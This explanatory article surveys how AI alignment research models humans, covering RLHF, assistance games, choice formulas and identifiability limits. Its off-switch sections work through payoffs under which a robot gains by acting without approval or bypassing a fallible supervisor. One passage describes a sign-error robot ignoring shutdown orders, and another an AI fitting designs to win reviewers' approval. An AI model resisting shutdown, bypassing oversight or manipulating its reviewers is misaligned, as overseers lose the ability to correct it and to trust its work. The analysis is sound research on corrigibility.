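# Models of humans in AI alignment research

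## What a human model is and where alignment research uses one

AI alignment aims to make an AI system act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Every alignment method assumes something about those people, such as how they choose, what they can check, or whether their wants change. A *human model* is an assumption of this kind. Some human models are equations, while others are closer to rules of thumb, such as the rule that a person who clicks on something is interested in it.

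Suppose an assistant shows a person a list of links, records the clicks and puts similar links higher next time. When the person clicks the top link, the assistant records the same click whatever the reason for it. If they compared the links and chose the best one, the click shows something about what they want. If they trusted the ordering, it mostly reflects the assistant's own earlier guess. If they clicked on impulse, they may prefer to see fewer such links.

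People's trust in a search engine's ordering can affect which results they click. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements while they searched with Google, and secretly swapped the top two results for some students. In 36 cases on the swapped pages, independent judges thought the second link was more promising. Students clicked only the first link in 10 of those cases, only the second in 7, both in 2 and neither in 17. The counts are small because only five students saw swapped pages, but students also favoured the top link on the unswapped pages, even though they looked at the first two results about equally often. The researchers then applied a different human model to the same click data, assuming that a person prefers a clicked link only to the links above it that they skipped. Preferences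 inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

Impulse is harder to correct for. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. In their mathematical model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user continues to the next item without deciding to. Longer sessions would mean happier users if there were no impulsive side, but with one, sessions can lengthen while the user does worse by their own considered standards. The platform in this model aims only to improve the user's welfare, but it goes wrong because it assumes *revealed preference*, the idea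 that what people choose shows what they want.

Collecting more clicks of the same kind won't settle which reading is right. Steinhardt and Evans made this point more generally in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, arguing that machine learning is good at predicting the signals it observes but much less useful for learning about the hidden variables behind them, such as preferences. Something has to connect the two, and Dragan (2023), in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, describes the human model as that connection, linking the feedback an AI sees to the reward in a person's head. When the assumed connection differs from how people really behave, researchers call this *misspecification*.

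### The basic definitions

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, and researchers use it to represent what someone wants. Writing a good one is hard. In a textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, and the robot gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

The usual setting for a reward function is a *Markov decision process*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) defines as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a rule P(s′|s, a) giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For the vacuum robot, a state is its position plus a list of the dirty rooms, and the actions are moving and cleaning. With γ = 0.9, the reward for cleaning a room counts for nine-tenths as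 much if it comes one step later. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. For example, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning infers that the person values coffee highly. The classic version assumes that the behaviour is optimal, or close to it.

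In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their answers, and the agent trained on that reward while the contractors kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

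An *assistance game* models the person as a player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function. Only the human knows its parameters, and the robot has to learn them during play. In a small example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person acting as if there were no robot makes two staples. A robot that expects the human to act this way concludes that staples matter much more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 later, so a sensible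 human in this game behaves in a way that classic inverse reinforcement learning rules out.

### Three jobs

The most familiar use of a human model is to infer what people want. Researchers use the model to estimate a reward function from evidence such as a person's clicks, coffee choices and comparisons of video clips. The estimate succeeds if it matches what the person actually wants, including wants that a designer might find odd.

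Predicting how people will respond to the AI is a different job, and the office-supplies game shows why it needs separate treatment. The human there chose one of each because of what the robot would do next. A robot that interprets the choice as perfect indifference between staples and paperclips gets the weight slightly wrong because it ignores what the person expected it to do. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish the AI's model of the human from the human's model of the AI. A robot sharing a workbench with someone may startle them even with a good plan if they expected a different one. They also found that the systems they surveyed that give people new information about a task commonly took the shortcut of assuming that the AI's picture of the person matched the person's picture of themselves. Failed prediction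 looks more dramatic on Kleinberg and colleagues' platform, where engagement climbs with each design change until users abruptly quit.

A human model can also stand for the supervisor whose judgements train or check the AI. Alongside human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic judge, a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more of the true reward. Real supervisors are much less accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Panels of three unaided raters, deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and the model was wrong. On the items that the model got wrong, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% unaided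 but 20.6% when the AI offered raters three candidate answers. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the assistance caused this drop, but it should still worry a designer who models the supervisor as an independent check on the AI.

RLHF uses the same comparison for both inference and supervision, so the two are easy to confuse. If a rater prefers the more confident of two answers and that answer is false, the comparison is accurate evidence of the rater's taste but fails as a check on the AI. Whether the human model is adequate depends on which of these the designer needed.

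In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, a summary of his paper with Mennatallah El-Assady, Lindner (2023) classifies the same research by whether the person instructs the AI, evaluates it or cooperates with it. These categories only partly match the earlier ones. For example, a robot cooperating with someone on an assembly line needs to both infer their goal and predict their next movement.

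### The standard simplified person

Researchers make a *simplification* when they deliberately leave out or distort a feature of real people in a human model. Much of the literature uses the same few simplifications, each of which makes some task easier. Together they describe a single individual who has fixed wants, is noisily rational, well informed and always attentive, and belongs to no organisation.

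- One individual. The assistance game of 2016 has a single human player. This helps with inference, since there is one set of reward parameters to find and no need for an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's judgements into one decision or one reward function.
- Fixed wants. The same game makes the human's reward parameters "static" by definition. Inference gets easier because Monday's choice and Friday's choice are evidence about the same thing. Prediction gets easier too, because nothing that the AI does can alter what the person is after. A *fixed human* goes further: a modelled person whose wants, habits and skills all stay the same whatever the AI does.
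- Noisily rational. People choose better options more often, with a probability that rises with the difference in reward (researchers also call this Boltzmann rationality). The trait serves inference by letting a learner shrug off the occasional slip. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected a middling amount of noise. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching, and one that expected perfection could not tell apart the many reward functions that recommend the same path.
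- Well informed. The person knows their own reward function and has no false beliefs about the situation. Inference benefits, because an odd choice never traces back to a mistake of fact. So does predicting how human and robot will act together: Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this trait to cut the cost of solving an assistance game by an exponential factor. The saving also let them relax the assumption that the human is rational, so one simplification paid for loosening another.
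- Always attentive. This one is for the supervisor, who gives the last item the same care as the first. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, at three to five seconds each. The method did allow for error, by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random, but the chance stayed at 10% however long the session ran.
- Outside any organisation. The supervisor has no employer, no instructions and no colleagues, so a designer can treat each judgement as the person's own. The contractors of 2017 did have instructions, a description of each task one or two sentences long, and their answers presumably reflected it.

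*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the preferences that reward learning assumes as static, complete, acontextual and asocial. "Complete" means that the person can rank any two options. Someone choosing between a career and a family may not be able to rank them, so this is a stronger assumption than it sounds.

### Where this person came from

The oldest parts of the human model come from philosophy and economics. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) starts its list of inherited assumptions with the most basic one, that human preferences and goals exist at all. It finds this assumption in Aristotle's *Topics*. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising the expected value of a single numerical utility. Revealed preference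 let economists infer utility from people's choices. The treatment of choices as noisy comes from statistics and psychology in the 1950s, in models of how people compare pairs of items. Christiano and colleagues explain their model by analogy with chess ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the difference in reward between two clips predicts how often a person prefers one to the other.

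Robotics came to need a human model rather late. According to Dragan, objectives weren't a concern while robots barely worked, because everyone knew that a robot arm should pick up the object and not hit anything. Once systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became good at pursuing objectives, the choice of objective became the problem, and her group began using what people do and say as evidence of what they want. The 2016 assistance-game paper came out of this work. It again borrowed from economics, this time the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with desires of their own. The robot has no such desires, so the only part of the problem left is that the employer knows something the robot doesn't.

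RLHF followed in 2017. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Later researchers applied the method to language models, and it became the best-known alignment technique after the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised as recently as November 2026) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preference data, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Lambert also calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training" today. Developers now train heavily on tasks whose answers a program can verify, so those tasks don't need a rater to judge which answer is better.

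Several of the people who built the standard human model think such models matter no less than before. Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, calls noisy rationality "completely wrong", if sometimes useful. Her group's theoretical work found that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the reward function learned from it, if the error is in just the wrong place. It also found that a better human model guarantees a better reward function under a mathematical condition that she thinks human behaviour almost satisfies. Lindner also wants more realistic models, but concedes that they will probably make the learning problems harder.

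A more basic objection is that people may not have formed their goals yet. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) draws on behavioural science for the finding that people often come to an AI without well-formed goals and work out what they want while using it. A student who asks for the answers to a problem set may, on reflection, have wanted to understand the material. However good an AI is at inference, it can't recover a goal that the student hasn't formed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the usual ways of fine-tuning language models treat preferences as homogeneous as well as static.

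The broadest challenge concerns the supervisor. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI safety needs social scientists*, called for experts on human behaviour to join the field. Irving returned to the theme with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere in *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026). They point out that human judgement enters at every stage of training: people curate the data, supply the preferences, audit the finished system and oversee it in use. They call the cognitive and social properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined", and name five bottlenecks in human supervision, from biased judgement to the limits of expertise. If they are right, verifiable tasks remove the rater from one part of the process, but people still decide what goes into training and whether to trust the resulting system.

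## Deciding which simplifications an argument can bear

Every model of humans leaves something out, so calling one unrealistic doesn't settle much. A designer needs to know whether a particular conclusion depends on what the model omits, and can check this with little effort before building anything. The first step is to write the conclusion in one sentence and list everything the argument for it assumes about people. The designer then replaces the assumptions, one at a time, with something closer to real behaviour and works out whether the conclusion still holds, weakens or reverses. If it still holds, the assumption is safe to keep for convenience. If it reverses, the designer needs either evidence that real people fit the assumption or a different argument.

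The off-switch game is a good example to practise on, because researchers have spent years relaxing its assumptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether an AI would let a person switch it off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, a robot is considering one action but doesn't know how good it would be for the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and the human knows what the action is worth. The conclusion under test is that such a robot will wait.

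### Relaxing the perfect human

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

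If the human makes the wrong call at rate e, good actions get through 1 − e of the time and contribute 6(1 − e), while bad ones get through e of the time and subtract 4e. Waiting therefore yields 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from ignoring the human only while e is below 0.4. The conclusion is weaker, but it holds unless the human is wrong at least two times in five.

If the robot is more confident, waiting is worthwhile only if the human makes far fewer errors. If the action is good with probability 0.95 and bad with probability 0.05, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10e, so the limit on human error falls to 0.05.

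| | Action good with probability 0.6 | Action good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waiting for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Error rate at which waiting stops paying | 40% | 5% |

With equal stakes, every mistake loses ten points, whoever makes it, so the robot should wait only for someone who errs less often than it would. When the robot is confident, the human has few mistakes to correct and many chances to block something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. When the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

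This analysis assumes that the robot's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that its action is good when it should be 60% confident, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot acts and gets an average payoff of 2, when waiting for the human would have given it 5. Making the robot doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't identify an action worth proposing.

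The single error rate is a simplification too. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human's reliability differ between good and bad actions. In their version, waiting beats acting when the harm the human would prevent, on average, exceeds the benefit the human would block. If a supervisor approves every good action but catches only one bad action in ten, the 0.95 robot still does slightly better by waiting (9.05 against 9). If a more careful supervisor catches every bad action but also blocks 6% of the good ones, the robot does slightly worse by waiting (8.93 against 9), so it has a reason to bypass that supervisor. If a bad action loses 100 points instead of 10, the robot should wait for the careful supervisor, and for anyone with a single error rate below about 34%.

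The robot's decision also depends on its beliefs about the human, which may be false. Suppose the 0.95 robot assumes a 2% error rate and the true rate is 20%. It waits and gets 7.5 instead of 9, but the human can still stop it. If it assumes 20% and the true rate is 2%, it loses only 0.3 points, but a competent human can no longer stop it. Overestimating the human loses more points in this calculation, but it is probably still the better mistake if something else in the design might be wrong. However, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that an AI that assumes a fallible human is rational will draw false conclusions from that person's mistaken approvals.

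### Relaxing the other assumptions

The human in the original game knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy, which works on 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system scores 3 points on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0. Legacy code on 2.0 fails harmlessly and scores −1, but modern code on 1.0 crashes the computer and scores −5.

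If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the pair averages 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the pair averages 1.75. The conclusion reverses even though the person makes no mistakes.

Full communication solves the problem. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve exactly the two matching combinations, for an average of 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their games, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited message makes the AI defer less often.

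The original game also lasts one round, with no penalty for asking the human. Freedman and Gleave relaxed both assumptions. Over 100 rounds, a robot told to switch off after its first proposal would rather stay on and try another idea, since 99 rounds remain. They restored deference by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A penalty for asking is harder to deal with. If each question loses the robot one point, the 0.95 robot no longer consults even a perfect human, because it expects 8.5 points from asking and 9 from acting without asking. The 0.6 robot still asks (5 points against 2). Some penalty is realistic, because a household robot that asked permission before touching each couch cushion would be useless. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their disobedient robots mostly pause or look for more information, and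 are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected.

A much worse failure appears when the AI is wrong about what the human could want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a robot a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) In half of all cases, the human would lose 50 points from a certain course of action, which a robot with the sign error values at +54. That robot goes ahead whatever the human orders, so the harmful action happens 5% of the time. Since the human can never gain more than 2 points, no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey it. Hard-coding obedience to the switch raises the human's expected reward to 0.9, but the benefit disappears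 once the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

Replacing an assumption can also make an AI easier to correct. Classic inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this affects a robot helping someone stack blocks. The human wants a square, the robot thinks an L is more likely, and two blocks are already stacked. Someone working alone would have to put the next block beside the stack to build a square, but could put it beside the stack or on top to build an L. Placing it beside the stack is therefore only twice as likely for a square as for an L. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of the L, it still thinks the L is more likely after seeing this move, and it finishes an L. Placing the block on top also leads to an L, so the human has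 no way to get a square, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

Now suppose the robot assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would have made the move that only an L allows, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants a square. In the class of games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human can convey any goal this way in a single move, whatever the robot believed beforehand. But a person who wants an L and puts the block at the side without thinking may get a square. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the extra responsiveness is worth having even when the model of the person is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who can see what the robot does and learn from it.

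Another response is to stop deriving deference from a human model. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that this gives exact deference in the one-round game even when both sides have private information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends values that can't be traded against each other, in a version of the game with a boundedly rational human. The driverless car would then obey even the toddler, because the human's error rate no longer affects whether the AI obeys.

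### Isolating a mechanism and saving effort

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion an *idealisation*. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes several reasons for it. In *Galilean* idealisation, scientists distort a system to make the calculation manageable, and expect to restore the detail once methods improve. In *minimalist* idealisation, they keep only the factors that produce the phenomenon and don't plan to restore the rest, because it would hide how the phenomenon comes about. They may also keep several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes.

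The off-switch game contains both minimalist and Galilean distortions. The single action and the perfect human are minimalist, since they isolate one mechanism, the link between an AI's uncertainty and its willingness to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma and say that they made it as simple as they could while still expecting its qualitative results to generalise. When they later studied a fallible human, they assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human is noisily rational. These assumptions are Galilean, since they were meant to make the incentive easy to compute, and Wängberg and colleagues later removed both.

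The right check depends on the kind of simplification. For an approximation, the designer needs an estimate of how large the resulting error could be. For an assumption that isolates a mechanism, the designer must ask whether anything left out could overpower that mechanism, as private information did in the file-deletion example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Models in Science* credits the philosopher Ronald Laymon with a test for approximations. As a real system gets closer to the ideal one, its behaviour should also get closer to the ideal behaviour. The 0.6 robot passes, since it waits for a human who errs 1% of the time just as it waits for a perfect one. A robot that is certain fails, because it loses nothing by waiting for a perfect human but does strictly better by acting if the human errs at all. A tiny error rate barely changes the payoffs but flips the robot's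 decision, which is what matters to anyone relying on the off switch.

Relaxing one assumption at a time can also miss cases where two relaxations together reverse a conclusion that neither changes alone. For the 0.6 robot, acting yields 2. It will wait for a human who errs 35% of the time (2.5), and it will give up one point to consult a perfect human (5), but it won't give up one point to consult a human who errs 35% of the time (1.5). In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues more radically that many scientific models don't divide into accurate and inaccurate parts whose contributions can be separated. Luo and Chua (2026) are more hopeful. They think philosophers have set too high a standard for checking an idealisation, and that scientists also check one by comparing different models or taking measurements. Relaxing assumptions in pairs is easy enough for a small game,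 but for a large model the only check available may be comparison with another model or with data on real people.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Economists faced the complaint about unrealistic people long before AI researchers did. The best-known answer is in Friedman's *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), which holds that important theories have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality". Milton Friedman's reason was that a good theory picks out the few elements needed for accurate predictions and leaves out everything else. He added that unrealistic assumptions don't by themselves make a theory important. On this view, it's pointless to ask whether people really are noisily rational, and a designer should ask only whether the model predicts what they do. (Economists usually read the essay this way, though Mäki, in *Unrealistic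 assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds several inconsistent positions in it.)

*Why Look Under the Hood?* (Hausman, 1992) replies by comparing a theory to a used car. A buyer needs a mechanic to look at the engine as well as a road test, because the road test covers only a sample of the conditions in which the buyer will drive and doesn't help in working out what to fix when the car breaks down. People who want to apply a theory in new circumstances have the same reasons to examine its assumptions as well as its predictions. Robert Lucas made a related point, known in economics as the Lucas critique, that a pattern in people's behaviour under one policy may not hold once the government changes the policy to exploit it.

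For example, suppose a perfect human in the off-switch game supervises many actions that each have a 0.6 chance of being good, and presses the switch 40% of the time. A model in which the human presses it at random 40% of the time predicts this frequency exactly, but it also implies that waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot should bypass the human and take 2 points. Waiting is actually worth 6, because the human stops only the bad actions. More generally, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, if an AI treats the human as a chance event, like lightning, it never has a positive reason to wait.

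As a defender of Friedman can point out, the random model does fail a predictive test, because it wrongly predicts that the human stops good and bad actions equally often. But running this test requires knowing which actions were good and thinking to sort the data that way, and the reason to do so comes from thinking about how the human decides. This defence works well enough for a model that only forecasts. It covers an AI that uses the model to choose its own actions only if the predictions tested include how people respond to those actions.

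### How much realism, and when

Some researchers would rather solve the abstract problem first. They reason that if nobody can design an AI that reliably defers to a rational, well-informed human, nobody should expect to design one that defers to a tired and distracted human. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, worked for years on small formal versions of the shutdown problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* connects MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult with the technical intuitions it gained from that work. Abstract work is better at showing that a design fails than that it succeeds, since a proof that an AI defers to a perfect human doesn't show how it would treat anyone else. Negative results can also depend on a simplification, so they need checking too. The block-stacking robot, for example, was impossible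 to correct only because it modelled people as acting alone.

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) say that most alignment researchers would agree that people are messy, but in practice treat the mess as a detail to add once the general problem is solved. They object that the right relation between an AI and a person depends a lot on what the person is like, above all because people's own motives conflict. They add that existing AI systems already have to deal with conflicted people and that more powerful ones will probably develop out of these, so researchers won't get to finish the abstract part before the human details matter.

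The history of the off-switch game mostly supports the view that conclusions depend on how the human is simplified, since changing what the human knows or how often they err was enough to reverse the game's conclusion. The abstract version was still useful because it gave researchers a list of assumptions to relax. A sensible compromise is to start with a simple model of the human and relax its assumptions before anyone relies on the result. For systems already in use, that means relaxing them now.

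Realism also has drawbacks. The most obvious is computational difficulty. Finding optimal strategies in an assistance game is generally intractable, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac could do it quickly only for games in which one move settles the human's goal. A detailed model also gives designers more to get wrong. In the discussion under Freedman and Gleave's post, one commenter argued that human irrationality does little damage if the AI knows exactly what form it takes, and that the trouble comes from being wrong about it. The reply was that eliminating such errors looks impossible, so it may be better to build systems that tolerate a wrong human model than to keep refining the model.

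Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, go further and argue that an accurate human model inside an AI is itself a hazard. In their example, an advanced AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people review the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to the reviewers. Their review therefore becomes a less independent check as the AI's model of them improves. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose score becomes a worse and worse measure of how well they know the subject.

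Their other main worry is bugs. An AI that understands people well is already close to one that can manipulate them, so a small error in its design could do more harm. An error that flips the sign of the AI's objective would also be less dangerous if that objective concerned abstract puzzles rather than human welfare. More speculatively, they warn that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own.

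Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it's hard to tell an AI what to do without some model of what people want, and that some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are meant to serve people. They also concede that even a set of puzzles carries information about whoever wrote it. They ask for more research on systems without human models alongside existing work.

Critics replied mainly that avoiding human models also means giving up much human oversight. People who judge how an AI reasons, and not just its results, inevitably teach it something about themselves, and that kind of oversight could prevent more harm than the extra knowledge causes. Critics added that what an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. Physics requires much less knowledge of people than marketing does, so developers could favour tasks like physics whatever training method they use. Garrabrant answered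 that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that far fewer researchers were working on manipulation.

Developers of general-purpose AI have since largely chosen training that is likely to produce human models. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested that training on human text and video would be more likely to do this than training in artificial environments, and today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of human text. Avoiding human models remains practical for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful to science without modelling anyone's approval. The argument about audits still applies to language models. A developer who gives one a more accurate picture of its reviewers should expect their approval to become weaker evidence that its work is good.

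## Modelling how people choose

Noisy rationality, the standard model of how people choose, has a simple formula. For two options, A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards that the person attaches to A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The number b, which is zero or more, measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At b = 0 they pick at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the better one. The formula depends only on b multiplied by the difference in reward, so it can give the same probabilities for someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully as for someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. Researchers often set b to 1 for everybody, so that the size of the rewards reflects both how strong a person's preferences are and how consistently they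 choose.

With more than two options, the probability of picking each one is proportional to exp(b × its reward). This version also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats pressing a robot's off switch as choosing to have the robot stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

### Random and systematic errors

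If b = 1 and the reward of option A is 1 higher than that of option B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.731, so the person picks A about 73% of the time. A learner that sees many of these choices can estimate the difference in reward from them, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, which here is ln(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1.

If the person loses concentration and answers at random half the time, A wins 0.5 × 73.1% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 61.6%, of the comparisons. A learner that assumes the person was always concentrating infers a difference of about 0.47, which is less than half the true value, but it still ranks A higher.

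Now suppose the person always concentrates but has a constant liking for flattery, and B is the flattering answer. If flattery adds 1.5 to B, the difference becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The person picks A only 38% of the time, so the learner ranks B above A. Collecting more comparisons makes the learner more confident in this wrong ranking.

Systematic error therefore distorts the ranking, while random error is mostly harmless to it. Random error can still change the ranking because it shrinks large differences proportionally more than small ones. For example, if one answer fixes two small faults, each worth 1, and another fixes a single fault worth 2.2, the second answer is better. But if the learner estimates each fault from separate comparisons by the half-attentive person, it gets 0.47 for each small fault and 0.85 for the large one. It then scores the first answer at 0.94 and ranks it higher.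 This can be corrected if the rate of random answers is known, and Christiano and colleagues tried to do so. Flattery can also be corrected for if the 1.5 is known and recognised as a mistake.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal wants

The learner can easily measure the effect of flattery by showing people pairs of answers that are identical except for the flattery. If people choose the flattering one 82% of the time, flattery adds 1.5. But the test doesn't show whether people want flattery or are fooled by it. If they want it, B is the better answer and the learner was right.

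Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is completely general. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. If someone always picks tea over coffee, three explanations predict their choices equally well: they want tea and are good at getting what they want, they want coffee and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or they want nothing in particular and pick tea out of a fixed habit.

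Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof assumes that the learner can already predict the person perfectly in every situation, so watching them for longer can't help. If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) the AI follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the AI lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

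Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning "wants tea, competent" into "wants coffee, does the opposite" takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The fixed-habit explanation is about as short as any explanation can be, since it just lists what the person does.

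A realistic explanation, by contrast, needs a planner that includes a lot of detail about people's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of someone's social security number affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture, but the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

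To infer what people want from their choices, a designer has to add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which wants are likely, or about what counts as a mistake, that nobody could learn from observation alone. Noisy rationality is one, because it implies that whatever people choose most often is what they want most. A weaker assumption is that people are close to noisily rational, and the designer then learns from data how they depart from it. Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the designer already knows what people want, and to assume that they make the same kinds of mistake elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that researchers who tried to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

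In the flattery example, the designer could assume that people don't want flattery to affect how they rate an answer, and subtract the 1.5. That seems reasonable for someone checking a tax calculation, but less so for someone who asked for encouragement. Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and the learner still needs an assumption about how reliable they are. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the values people report can change with the order of the questions.

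People do work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. People don't share all of these assumptions, since the paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The theorem means that designers can't rely on data to determine a learner's assumptions about human error. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody would build a learner without any such assumptions.

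### How wrong the choice model can be

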